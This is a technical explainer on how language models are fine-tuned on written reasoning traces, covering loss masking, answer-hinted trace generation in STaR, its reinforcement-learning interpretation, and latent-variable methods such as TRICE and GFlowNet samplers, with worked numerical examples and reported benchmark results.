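# Writing reasoning traces from known answers to train language models, and masking the training loss

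## How a language model learns from a written reasoning trace

A reasoning trace, also called a rationale or a chain of thought, is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes, in words or symbols, between a question and its final answer. A model can learn to write such steps by training on examples in which a person or another model has already written them. Many datasets contain only questions and correct answers, so developers add the missing steps afterwards, often using a model that has the correct answer in its input. They then use a loss mask to specify which parts of the finished example the new model should learn to produce.

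### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Training applies the same computation to text that already exists. At each position, the training program takes the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows and computes its negative natural logarithm, which is the loss at that position. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.61 for 0.01. The program then computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss.

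This quantity is usually called cross-entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives the target distribution as probability 1 on the token in the example and 0 on every other token. The loss therefore gives no credit for equivalent alternatives. If the example has "3 × 4" and the model favoured "4 × 3", the loss is the same as if it had favoured an unrelated word.

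When the model predicts the fiftieth token during training, the first forty-nine come from the example, even if the model would have written something different. This is called teacher forcing. Because the whole text is known in advance, a computer can score every position in one pass. When the model is in use, there is no example, and each token it writes becomes part of its own input. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that these two phases should be treated separately. A common criticism of next-token prediction is that small errors compound as the model writes. They point out that this criticism assumes training has produced an accurate predictor. They built a small planning task on which teacher forcing fails to produce one, for two different model architectures, although the task is easy to learn by other means.

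The compounding problem is called exposure bias. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes it as the mismatch that arises when a model trains on correct prefixes but then has to continue from its own predictions. For reasoning traces, the worry is that a student (the model in training) that has only continued from correct steps has had no practice continuing from a flawed one.

### The masked loss

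Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, is next-token training on a chosen set of examples, applied to a model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Each example has a prompt and a response, and the aim is a model that produces the response when given the prompt. Developers rarely want every token to count equally. A user will supply the question, for instance, so there may be little point in teaching the student to write it (whether that is so is a question with evidence of its own). A loss mask gives each token a weight m_t, usually 1 or 0, and the loss becomes

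L = − [ Σ m_t · log p(y_t | y_1 … y_(t−1)) ] / [ Σ m_t ]

Here y_t is the token at position t, and the vertical bar means "given". The top line adds up the losses of the tokens that count, and the bottom line divides by the number of those tokens.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, used the undivided version for Tülu, an early family of open chat models, and counted only the assistant's side of each conversation. *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same assistant-only rule for a large model. In *NeoHorse-1* (2026), which concerns agents that use tools, the mask is 1 for the model's reasoning, its tool calls, its visible replies and the token that ends a response, and 0 for system instructions, user messages, tool results and padding.

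The choice of denominator affects how much weight each example gets. In *NeoHorse-1* both sums run over a whole batch of examples, so every counted token has the same weight, and a trace of 5,000 tokens has a hundred times the weight of one of 50. Averaging within each example first would give the two traces equal weight.

In this invented example of masking, the student trains on the question "What is 3 × 4 − 2?", a two-step trace, and the answer 10. For brevity, the table treats short phrases as single tokens and omits the start marker before the first one. The last three columns show the mask.

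| Token | Part | Probability | −log p | All tokens | Response only | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is | question | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 × 4 | question | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| − 2 | question | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ? | question | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 × 4 | trace, step 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| = 12 | trace, step 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
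| 12 − 2 | trace, step 2 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| = 10 | trace, step 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | answer | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| end of response | answer | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Loss L** | | | | **1.15** | **0.15** | **0.015** |

The loss differs by a factor of more than seventy across the three columns, even though the student, the text and the ten predictions are the same. Comparing losses computed under different masks therefore doesn't show which student is better.

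When every token counts toward the loss, the question contributes 92% of the total, because nothing before it reveals which numbers it will contain. Real examples can be just as lopsided. The machine-learning writer Raschka describes a record with 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens, where about 95% of the terms in the loss come from the prompt. When only the response counts, more than half of the remaining loss comes from the first token of the first step, because that token nearly determines the ones after it.

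If only the answer counts towards the loss, the model has almost nothing left to learn, because "= 10" comes right before the "10". This happens in practice. In *EKLAV*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained models to rank documents by relevance. They kept another model's reasoning in the training sequence but computed the loss only on the final verdict or ranking. When the second pass through the data began, the training loss fell roughly tenfold while the loss on held-out examples barely moved. They interpret this as a sign that the models had memorised answers, and note that the reasoning left in the sequence can also reveal the answer.

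The rule for multiplying probabilities puts the same point more generally. The probability of the whole response splits into two factors:

p(trace, answer | question) = p(trace | question) × p(answer | question, trace)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Training with a response-only mask includes both factors in the loss, while training with an answer-only mask includes only the second. In the table, the first factor is 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 0.41, and the second is about 0.97, so nearly all the room for improvement is in the first factor, which the answer-only mask excludes.

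### A masked token is still an input

A loss mask removes a token from the training targets but leaves it in the text, so the model still predicts every later token with the masked one in context.

Suppose someone deletes the trace from the example above instead of masking it. The student must then predict "10" from the question alone, and the probability of that token might drop from 0.98 to 0.30. The answer-only loss would rise from 0.015 to about 0.61. The targets are the same in both cases, but the context is different, so the student learns p(answer | question) instead of p(answer | question, trace).

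Experiments that compare training with and without traces must use the same loss mask in both runs. Otherwise, no one can tell whether a difference in results came from the trace or the mask. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of small models on mathematics problems in Bangla, used the same problems for two training runs, one with the answer alone as the response and one with a trace followed by the answer. Both runs computed the loss only on the response tokens.

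Masked tokens still contribute to the gradient, although people often say they "receive no gradient". The model's layers compute a representation of each token, which is a list of numbers based on that token and the ones before it. Later positions use these representations through an operation called attention. The probability of "10" therefore depends on the numbers computed at "12 − 2", and those depend on the model's parameters. To work out how the parameters affect the answer's loss, the training program has to calculate backward through the masked positions too. Singh and colleagues argue formally that the derivative of the answer loss with respect to a representation at a masked reasoning token can be nonzero.

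When the loss on the trace is masked, the trace serves only as fixed input. Training on the answer can change how the student processes that input, but no term in the loss trains the student to write that trace or any other. The student's own traces may still change, because it uses the same parameters to process and write text, but only an experiment can show whether they improve.

In software, the mask is usually a second copy of the sequence that holds the targets. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library, the loss function skips any target with the value −100 by default. Raschka warns that it is easy to shift the targets once too often. The model predicts the first response token from the position of the last prompt token, so an extra shift drops the first response token or scores the wrong one. In the example above, dropping that token would remove more than half of the response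 loss. Masking does not save computation on the prompt, because the model still has to process all of it.

### Why the traces are missing

People record answers far more often than they record how they reached them. For example, an exam key lists results, and a software repository keeps the corrected code. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes human writing on the web as a compressed record of the thinking behind it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that expert-checked question-answer pairs are abundant, but the derivations that should go with them are scarce.

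Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, had 22,000 buggy programs, each with a fix written by a person but no explanation of how anyone had found the bug. For other tasks, they fine-tuned a model before starting reinforcement learning. They skipped fine-tuning on the fixes for this task because they wanted models that reason before they repair. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, found that ordinary fine-tuning on responses without traces can quickly stop a reasoning model from writing traces.

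Paying people to write the steps is possible but slow. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) judged that building such a dataset by hand for every interesting problem was infeasible, and observed that filling in templates works only where someone already has a general solution or workable rules of thumb. They instead had a model write the traces, giving it the correct answer as a hint wherever it had failed without one.

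That remedy introduces a distinction between forward and answer-conditioned traces. A forward trace is sampled from p(trace | question), with only the question in the model's input. An answer-conditioned trace is sampled from p(trace | question, answer), with the correct answer in the input as well. The two can look quite different. For example, if a puzzle asks for a number that meets several conditions and the answer is 41, a forward trace has to try candidates and discard some. An answer-conditioned trace may open with "let us test 41", which is a valid first step but one that nothing in the question suggests.

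The student will face questions without answers, so developers remove the hint from each example before training. The student then learns to produce, from the question alone, text that another model wrote with more information. Peng and colleagues treat the distance between the distributions of text written with and without the hint as the central problem of the method. Measurement is needed to determine how large that distance is and how much harm it does.

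### Imitation and reward

SFT needs a trace to copy. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not, which is why it has become the main alternative for problems with checkable answers. The student writes its own trace and answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. Damani and colleagues set the two aims side by side. With x for the prompt and y for the response, they come to this:

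SFT: maximise the average of log p(y | x) over responses y in the dataset

Reinforcement learning: maximise the average of 1[y is correct] over responses y that the student writes itself

The bracketed term is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model reached it. The effect was clear on the bug-fixing task, where models trained on the reward passed more tests but tended to rewrite the whole program, even when instructed not to. Models trained on human fixes made small, human-looking edits that often failed to fix the bug.

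The best-known demonstration that a student can learn without written traces is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped SFT. They rewarded correct final answers and a required format, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew longer and began to include checks and fresh starts, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the team returned to written examples, collecting thousands to train on before reinforcement learning.

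Written traces are worth keeping because they are readable, and also because they provide a gradient even on problems the student can't solve. GRPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, has the student attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts. If two attempts out of eight succeed, training favours those two over the other six. If all eight fail, the gradient vanishes, as *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, and the student learns nothing from those attempts. A written trace supplies a target at every token, however hard the problem. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) attributes the efficiency of SFT to this density of targets, but cites earlier findings that what students learn this way carries over less well to unfamiliar tasks.

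A developer who has questions and answers but no reasoning must therefore choose where the trace comes from and which of its tokens count toward the training loss. The trace can come from the student, a stronger model, or a model that has been shown the answer. The choice of tokens can weaken or strengthen the effect of that source. If every token of an answer-conditioned trace counts, the student learns to write text of that kind. If the trace is masked, the student isn't trained to write it, but may still come to rely on having a trace of that quality.

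## Asking a model to justify the correct answer

The practice of showing a model the answer while it writes a trace, then hiding that answer again for training, goes back to STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman and colleagues started with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers, and about ten worked examples that included reasoning. Their loop has six steps:

1. Put the worked examples in front of each question and have the current model write a trace and an answer.
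2. Keep the traces that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model try again.
4. Keep the traces that now end correctly, and delete the hint from the stored example.
5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept.
6. Go back to step 1 with the new model, until accuracy stops rising.

They called the part that uses hints "rationalization". Restarting from the original model in step 5 limits overfitting. Only the training data carries over between rounds, and a better model writes it each time.

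The hint is a small change to the prompt. In one multiple-choice example, the question is "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?" and the options are a mouth, a grocery cart, a supermarket, a fruit basket and a fruit market. The hinted version has the word CORRECT next to the grocery cart. The trace below it starts from the requirement that the answer be a place where groceries go before checkout, and ends with the cart because it "makes the most sense for holding grocery items". This worked example shows the model how to use a marked option. The mark is removed when the model trains on the hinted traces it has written, so it trains on five unmarked options followed by a trace that leads to the correct one.

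### Why the loop stalls without hints

Without steps 3 and 4, the model trains only on questions it already answers correctly. Each round may enable it to solve a few more, but questions it always fails add nothing to the training data. Improvement ends once a round yields no newly solved questions. On addition problems without hints, the model improved in stages, generally doing badly on sums of one length until it had mastered the next shorter length. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

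GRPO still stalls on questions that the model never solves. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) collected 595 such questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, keeping only those that the model failed in all 64 attempts. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) ran a simulation in which GRPO reached 99.1% on easy problems and 0.0% on hard ones after three passes through the data.

An alternative to hints is to sample more answers to each question, with more randomness in the choice of tokens. Zelikman and colleagues found that this made their models worse. It produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and on addition the written working turned into nonsense. Ten samples also take about ten times as much computation as one. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) nevertheless reported gains on MATH and on programming problems with Google's PaLM 2 models, using ReST-EM, a method based on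 repeated sampling without hints. The earlier failure may have been largely due to the weakness of the 2022 model, because a weak model's rare correct answers are more likely to be lucky.

### The filter as a reward of 0 or 1

Keeping the correct traces and training on them looks like a rule of thumb, but it approximates a standard reinforcement learning method, the policy gradient. Write x for a question, y for its correct answer, and r and ŷ for the trace and answer the model samples. The expected number of correct answers is

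J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) ]

where the sum runs over questions and the bracketed term is the usual reward for a correct answer. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x) ]

The last factor is what SFT computes when it trains on a trace and its answer. Multiplying it by 1 or 0 keeps or removes it, which is what the filter does. STaR departs from the formula by taking the model's most probable token at each step instead of sampling, and by making many updates on the same batch of traces.

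*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that throwing away the failures keeps training stable, because an objective made only of successes has an upper bound. An objective that also pushes down the log-probability of failures can grow without limit.

The formula also shows why training neglects hard questions. If the model solves one question 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, the first contributes a training example 90 times as often. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) attributes STaR's tendency to ignore difficult questions to this objective. It argues for treating the trace as a hidden variable and maximising the logarithm of the success probability instead.

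Hinted traces don't fit this derivation because the formula averages over forward traces, and hinted traces are answer-conditioned. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each example by the trace's probability under the unhinted model divided by its probability under the hinted one. If the hinted model writes a certain trace one time in a hundred, and the unhinted model would write it one time in 100,000, that trace should count for a thousandth of an ordinary one, but STaR counts it in full. Zelikman and colleagues recognised that hinting amounts to off-policy sampling (learning from text that a different policy produced) and left the connection to future work.

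Omitting the weight seems to be more than a simple mistake, though, because including it would make traces that the model would almost never generate by itself count for almost nothing, and the loop would return to near the point where it stalled. When the weight is omitted, those traces change the parameters a lot, because the loss is largest on tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

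Another way to remove the mismatch is to leave the hint in the input during training. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for questions on which every attempt fails, and drops the hints only when the model is in use. The model therefore trains on text it has just produced under the same conditions. However, it may come to depend on the hints. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) found that when models were trained with the first half of a solution as the hint, removing it sharply reduced their pass@k on the training problems, which is the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. In the simulation from *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, a model trained with the full reasoning and answer in its input fell to 1%, the level of chance, without them. STaR avoids this failure by deleting the hint before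 training.

### What the hints added

Zelikman and colleagues tested the loop on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They generated 50,000 sums of one- to five-digit numbers and drew 10,000 of them for each round. In the traces, the model added the digits from right to left and noted each carry. The hint was the correct total, placed before the working. After 16 rounds, accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums and their answers, without traces. The loop drew on a larger pool of problems, so the traces may not account for all of the 13-point difference.

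The other two tests were CommonsenseQA, which has everyday questions with five options each, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Both have separate published results for the loop with and without hints.

| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Trained on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| Loop without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
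| Loop with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| Training questions used, without hints | 69.7% | 25.0% |
| Training questions used, with hints | 86.7% | 28.7% |

The 72.5% is the best-known result because GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, had scored 73.0% after training on answers only. Training without hints produced most of the improvement over answer-only training. The hints added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA, or about 45 of the 1,221 evaluation questions.

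On GSM8K, the run with hints scored 0.6 points higher, about 8 questions out of 1,319, but it had also gone on for ten more rounds. That difference is too small to count as evidence that hints helped. The absolute scores are also dated. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, measured 90.7% on GSM8K for Qwen3-1.7B, which has less than a third of GPT-J's parameters.

On CommonsenseQA, the gain from hints depended on whether the fine-tuning text included the worked examples. When Zelikman and colleagues left the examples out, hints raised accuracy by 9 points, from 60.9% to 69.9%. Hints and worked examples seem to have provided some of the same benefit.

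Some of the benefit was indirect, because training with hints also helped the model solve more questions unaided. By the end of the hinted run on CommonsenseQA, it was solving 78.2% of the training questions without a hint, compared with 69.7% in the run without hints. Hinted traces added only another 8.5% of the questions. On GSM8K, they added 0.5% of the training questions, or about 37 problems.

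### What gets through the filter

A correct final answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning when guesses are often right. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the correct answer on 40% of questions and guesses at random on the rest. With five options, 12% of all questions are lucky guesses, which make up 23% of the traces that the filter keeps. With two options, lucky guesses make up 43% of the kept traces. Zelikman and colleagues list this as a limitation of STaR and describe filtering out bad reasoning in such tasks as an open problem. The loop also needs a model that starts above chance. It failed to start with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition.

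Open-ended mathematics is safer, but a model can still reach the right answer by invalid means. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) catalogues such solutions. In one, the model computed a probability of 9/20 where the true value was 7/22. The problem asked for the numerator plus the denominator, and both fractions give 29. In another, a wrong equation led to x = −827, and the next line gave the correct x = 73 without deriving it.

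A hint weakens the check further, since the model can copy the answer instead of deriving it. How much this matters depends on the task. On addition problems, a mistake in the working usually led to a wrong total, though less reliably when the model could see the right one. In CommonsenseQA, the chosen option doesn't have to follow from the trace.

The randomly chosen hinted traces in the STaR paper mostly contain little reasoning. When asked what would easily hide a snake, with "thick forest" marked as correct, the model restated the question and gave the answer. For a question about where a town's courthouse usually stands, it wrote a sentence about capital cities and then concluded "center of town". Many traces follow one template: the answer must have some property, the marked option has it, so the marked option is the answer. Zelikman and colleagues thought this looked more like template-matching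 than reasoning, although they judged the hinted traces about as good as those the untrained model wrote without hints.

The clearest failure came from a variant that kept some hints in the training data so that the model would not lose the ability to use them. The question was where Billy might have been while waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The trace explains that people can wait for flights at an airport, but then answers "train station". The filter accepts the trace because "train station" is the marked answer.

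A small test of trace quality with human judges covered only the loop without hints. Twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations of correct answers, and were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's trace above the one it had written before training. They were also 74% more likely to prefer the trained model's trace to an explanation written by a person. The human explanations came from a crowdsourced collection in which one irrelevant sentence about rivers appears more than 400 times, so this second comparison makes the model's traces look better than they are.

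Zelikman and colleagues also warn that the loop amplifies whatever leads to correct answers on a dataset, including the dataset's social biases, and that hints can lead the model to biased answers it would not have reached unaided. A correct answer also does not show that the trace is faithful, because the model may choose an option immediately and then write a trace to fit it.

### Later tests of the loop

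Researchers now use STaR mainly as a baseline, and its results on recent models are modest. *Through the Lens of Contrast* (2026) applied it to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images as well as text. Scores rose on three of six benchmarks and fell on the other three, lowering the average by 0.1 points.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, measured calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. They asked each model whether its own answer was correct and took the probability of "yes" as its confidence. They then grouped answers by confidence and calculated the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, with 0 being perfect. They trained the models with three rounds of STaR on MATH. The implementation notes describe filtering by final answer, with no mention of hints, so the results probably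 apply only to the filter.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.30% | 3.46% | 0.841 | 0.838 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.56% | 7.38% | 0.376 | 0.382 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.30% | 13.46% | 0.496 | 0.494 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.44% | 38.16% | 0.101 | 0.124 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.66% | 43.20% | 0.093 | 0.273 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.86% | 49.52% | 0.196 | 0.179 |

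Yeom and colleagues argue that training only on successes makes models overconfident, because they never learn to tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. The mechanism is plausible, but their results support it only weakly. Calibration error rose in three models and fell in three, and the only large change was in Qwen-3-4B. On GSM8K, that same model's error fell from 0.364 to 0.099. To reduce overconfidence, they kept the failed attempts and trained the model to label them as wrong. On MATH, this gave the 4B model an error of 0.137, well below STaR's, but gave the 1.7B model an error of 0.297, well above STaR's.

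### Inverted questions and right-to-left models

Two other lines of work also go by the name of backward or reverse reasoning. Neither involves a hidden answer.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners*, inverted the questions. For example, the original question is how many apples John and Emma have together if John has 3 and Emma has 2. The inverted question is how many John has if they have 5 together and Emma has 2. The original answer is now part of the question, so the model is given it both in training and in use, and there is no hint to remove.

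Their method, RevThink, uses a larger teacher model to write a trace for the original question, an inverted question, and a trace for the inverted question. The teacher sees the original answer when it composes the inverted question, but solves that question without any hint. A final check discards pairs that contradict each other. The student then trains on three tasks with equal weight:

- from the question, write its trace
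- from the question, write the inverted question
- from the inverted question, write its trace

In use, the student performs only the first task. With Mistral-7B as the student, average accuracy over eight datasets was 63.2%, against 56.1% for training on the teacher's ordinary traces. Training on two ordinary traces per question, a fairer comparison, gave 57.5%. Nearly half of the remaining 5.7-point gap comes from one dataset about dates. On GSM8K, the advantage was under 2 points with Mistral-7B and disappeared with Gemma-7B.

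Training only on solving inverted questions gave the worst results of any combination, sometimes worse than those of the untrained student. Chen and colleagues suggest that inverted questions differ too much from the test questions. The gain seems to come from learning both to pose the inverted question and to solve the original.

Liu and colleagues object that RevThink can only reinforce what a student already knows, and that its filter may throw out the hard cases. They used DeepSeek-R1 to write three kinds of inverted question. The first swaps a known quantity with the unknown, as in the apples example. The second gives an intermediate result and asks what must have been true to produce it, and the third presents a flawed solution and asks for the error. The traces work back from the goal to the given facts, and a tag at the start marks them as backward reasoning. After SFT on easy and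 then hard problems, reinforcement learning taught the models to choose between forward and backward reasoning. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over four test sets fell from 82.7% to 82.0% after SFT, though two smaller models improved at that stage. Reinforcement learning then raised Qwen3-8B's average to 84.7%.

In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained reversed models with 2 and 7 billion parameters to predict each token from the ones after it. For comparison, they trained ordinary models of the same sizes on the same 435 billion tokens. Given the working "3*7 = 21" and a note about eating three eggs a day, the reversed model writes a question about a cat that loves eggs. STaR, by contrast, always writes from left to right, and only the contents of its prompt change.

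As a problem solver, the reversed model is poor. At 7 billion parameters it scored 1.7% on GSM8K, against 16.8% for its ordinary twin, and 1.2% against 13.4% on a programming test. Yin and colleagues found a better use for it in choosing among answers that other models had written. An ordinary model proposes a response y to a question x, and the reversed model estimates how likely the question is given that response. The combined score is

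p_forward(y | x)^(1−λ) · p_reverse(x | y)^λ

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of the reversed model. A response that ignores a condition in the question should score badly, because it gives the reversed model little basis for reconstructing that condition. With 64 candidates per problem, QwenMath-7B rose from 78.0% to 80.8% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with taking its single most probable response. The other comparison was with a random pick from the 64, which scored 73.9%. Neither shows whether the reversed model does better than a simple majority vote over the same candidates.

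## Treating the trace as a hidden variable and the answer as evidence

A derivation that treats the trace as a hidden variable can account for hinted traces, which the policy-gradient derivation of STaR's filter cannot. In this hidden-variable view, the recorded answer is evidence about the missing trace, and probability theory determines how much weight each possible trace should get.

### The gradient as an average over traces

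Write x for the question, y for the correct answer and z for a trace. A model can reach the same answer by many routes, so its chance of answering correctly is a sum over all of them:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the prior, the chance that the model writes trace z from the question alone. The second is the likelihood, the chance that it gives the right answer after writing z. Training should raise the logarithm of the sum. Since ∇f = f · ∇ log f, its gradient is

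∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_z ∇[ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) ] / p(y | x)

Applying the same rule to each term gives

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_z [ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) / p(y | x) ] · ∇ log[ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) ]

By Bayes' rule, the first bracket is p(z | x, y), the posterior. This is the probability that the model wrote z, given that it ended with y. Splitting the last logarithm in two gives

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x, y) · [ ∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, z) ]

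SFT with a response-only mask computes the last bracket. In principle, then, a developer can draw traces from the posterior, remove the answer from the prompt, and train on the trace and answer as usual. This requires no importance weight, provided the traces come from the posterior.

The logarithm also corrects STaR's tendency to neglect hard questions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, show that filtered SFT and reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 train the model towards this same posterior, but weight each question by p, the model's accuracy on it. In GRPO the weight is √(p / (1 − p)), which is 3 at 90% accuracy and 0.1 at 1%, whereas with the logarithm it is 1 for every question.

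### An example with three traces

Suppose a model can write only three traces for a question. One is sound, one is flawed but often reaches the right answer by luck, and one is wrong.

| Trace | Prior | Chance of the right answer | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Lucky | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.21** | **1.00** |

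Knowing the answer raises the share of the sound trace from 10% to 43%, and that of the lucky trace from 30% to 43%. The answer is evidence against any trace that rarely leads to it, but a lucky trace leads to it fairly often, so more than half of the posterior samples still contain bad reasoning.

The average chance of a right answer rises from 0.21 to 0.52. *RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proves that conditioning on the answer can never lower this average. The new average is μ + σ²/μ, where μ is the old average and σ² is the variance of the chances. Here that is 0.21 + 0.31.

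That result concerns the chance of a right answer, which is only a proxy for good reasoning. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) states that the average of another quality measure doesn't fall if, under the prior, its covariance with the chance of a right answer is zero or more. This condition can fail on hard problems. In the example, if the sound method were so long that slips cut its chance of success to 0.1, its share would drop from 10% to under 8%.

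Repeating the process would help if the chances of success stayed fixed. Each round multiplies a trace's share by its chance of success, and after three rounds the sound trace would have 90%. But the second term of the gradient trains the model to give the right answer after whatever trace it has drawn, so it also raises the lucky trace's chance of success above 0.3. And some flawed traces always give the right answer, such as the invalid probability calculation whose numerator and denominator happened to add up to 29, so no number of rounds would reduce their share relative to sound ones.

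### TRICE: keeping an old success until a new one arrives

A model that writes from left to right can't sample from the posterior directly. Choosing the next token with the right probability requires computing how likely each candidate is to lead eventually to y, which is a sum over every possible continuation. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) note in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* that these token-by-token probabilities are hard to compute, even though a finished trace is easy to score.

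Rejection sampling avoids the problem. The model writes forward traces until one ends in the right answer, and that trace is an exact sample from the posterior. The average number of attempts is 1/p(y | x), which is about five in the example and 1,000 for a question the model solves 0.1% of the time.

TRICE, the method in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, spreads these attempts over the whole of training:

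1. Store one trace for each question, written by a model that may see the answer.
2. At each training step, take a batch of questions and have the current model write a new forward trace for each.
3. If the new trace ends correctly, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise, keep the old one.
4. Train on the stored traces that are correct, and skip any question that has none yet.

The stored traces form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. If the model stayed fixed, the chain would converge to the posterior. The hinted trace only starts the chain, and the first successful forward trace replaces it. On hard questions that may take a long time, and the model changes in the meantime, so the method is approximate.

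TRICE's second component reduces the random variation in the gradient. The log-probability gradient of a model's own samples averages to zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. TRICE can therefore subtract β times the new trace's gradient without changing the average. If the new trace is correct, its gradient is scaled by 1 − β. If it is wrong, the update makes the stored correct trace more likely and the new one less likely. TRICE sets β to roughly the current success rate, so at 90% accuracy the gradient of a new correct trace gets a weight of 0.1, while that of a wrong trace is subtracted with a weight of 0.9. The variation disappears as accuracy approaches 100%.

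The experiments used Google's PaLM 2-M and trained only a short series of vectors placed before the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 27 reasoning tasks, most with 150 training examples.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 70.4% | 19.4% |
| Human-written traces | not tested | 58.6% |
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | 77.9% |
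| TRICE without variance reduction | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| TRICE with variance reduction | 72.8% | 74.7% |

TRICE beat STaR on both GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. STaR never found a correct trace for about 20% of the GSM8K training questions, compared with about 1% for TRICE. On 19 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, STaR's final loss was so low that the model must have memorised its traces. TRICE learned faster than plain rejection sampling on GSM8K, but rejection sampling ended 3 points higher.

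### Sampling traces in proportion to a reward

Hu and colleagues trained a model to do the sampling itself, using generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a reward. Here the reward for a trace is p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), the product column of the table. A perfectly trained sampler would write the three traces in the ratio 3 : 3 : 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same reward could produce a model that writes the lucky trace every time, because that trace ties for the highest reward.

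Training compares different points at which the same trace could have stopped, which avoids computing the sum over all traces. For any two of these points, the ratio of the sampler's probabilities of stopping there should equal the ratio of the rewards, and the loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two ratios. The training traces can come from any source, including a store of earlier ones. For reasoning tasks, the sampler sees only the question, so it can work on new questions without a hint.

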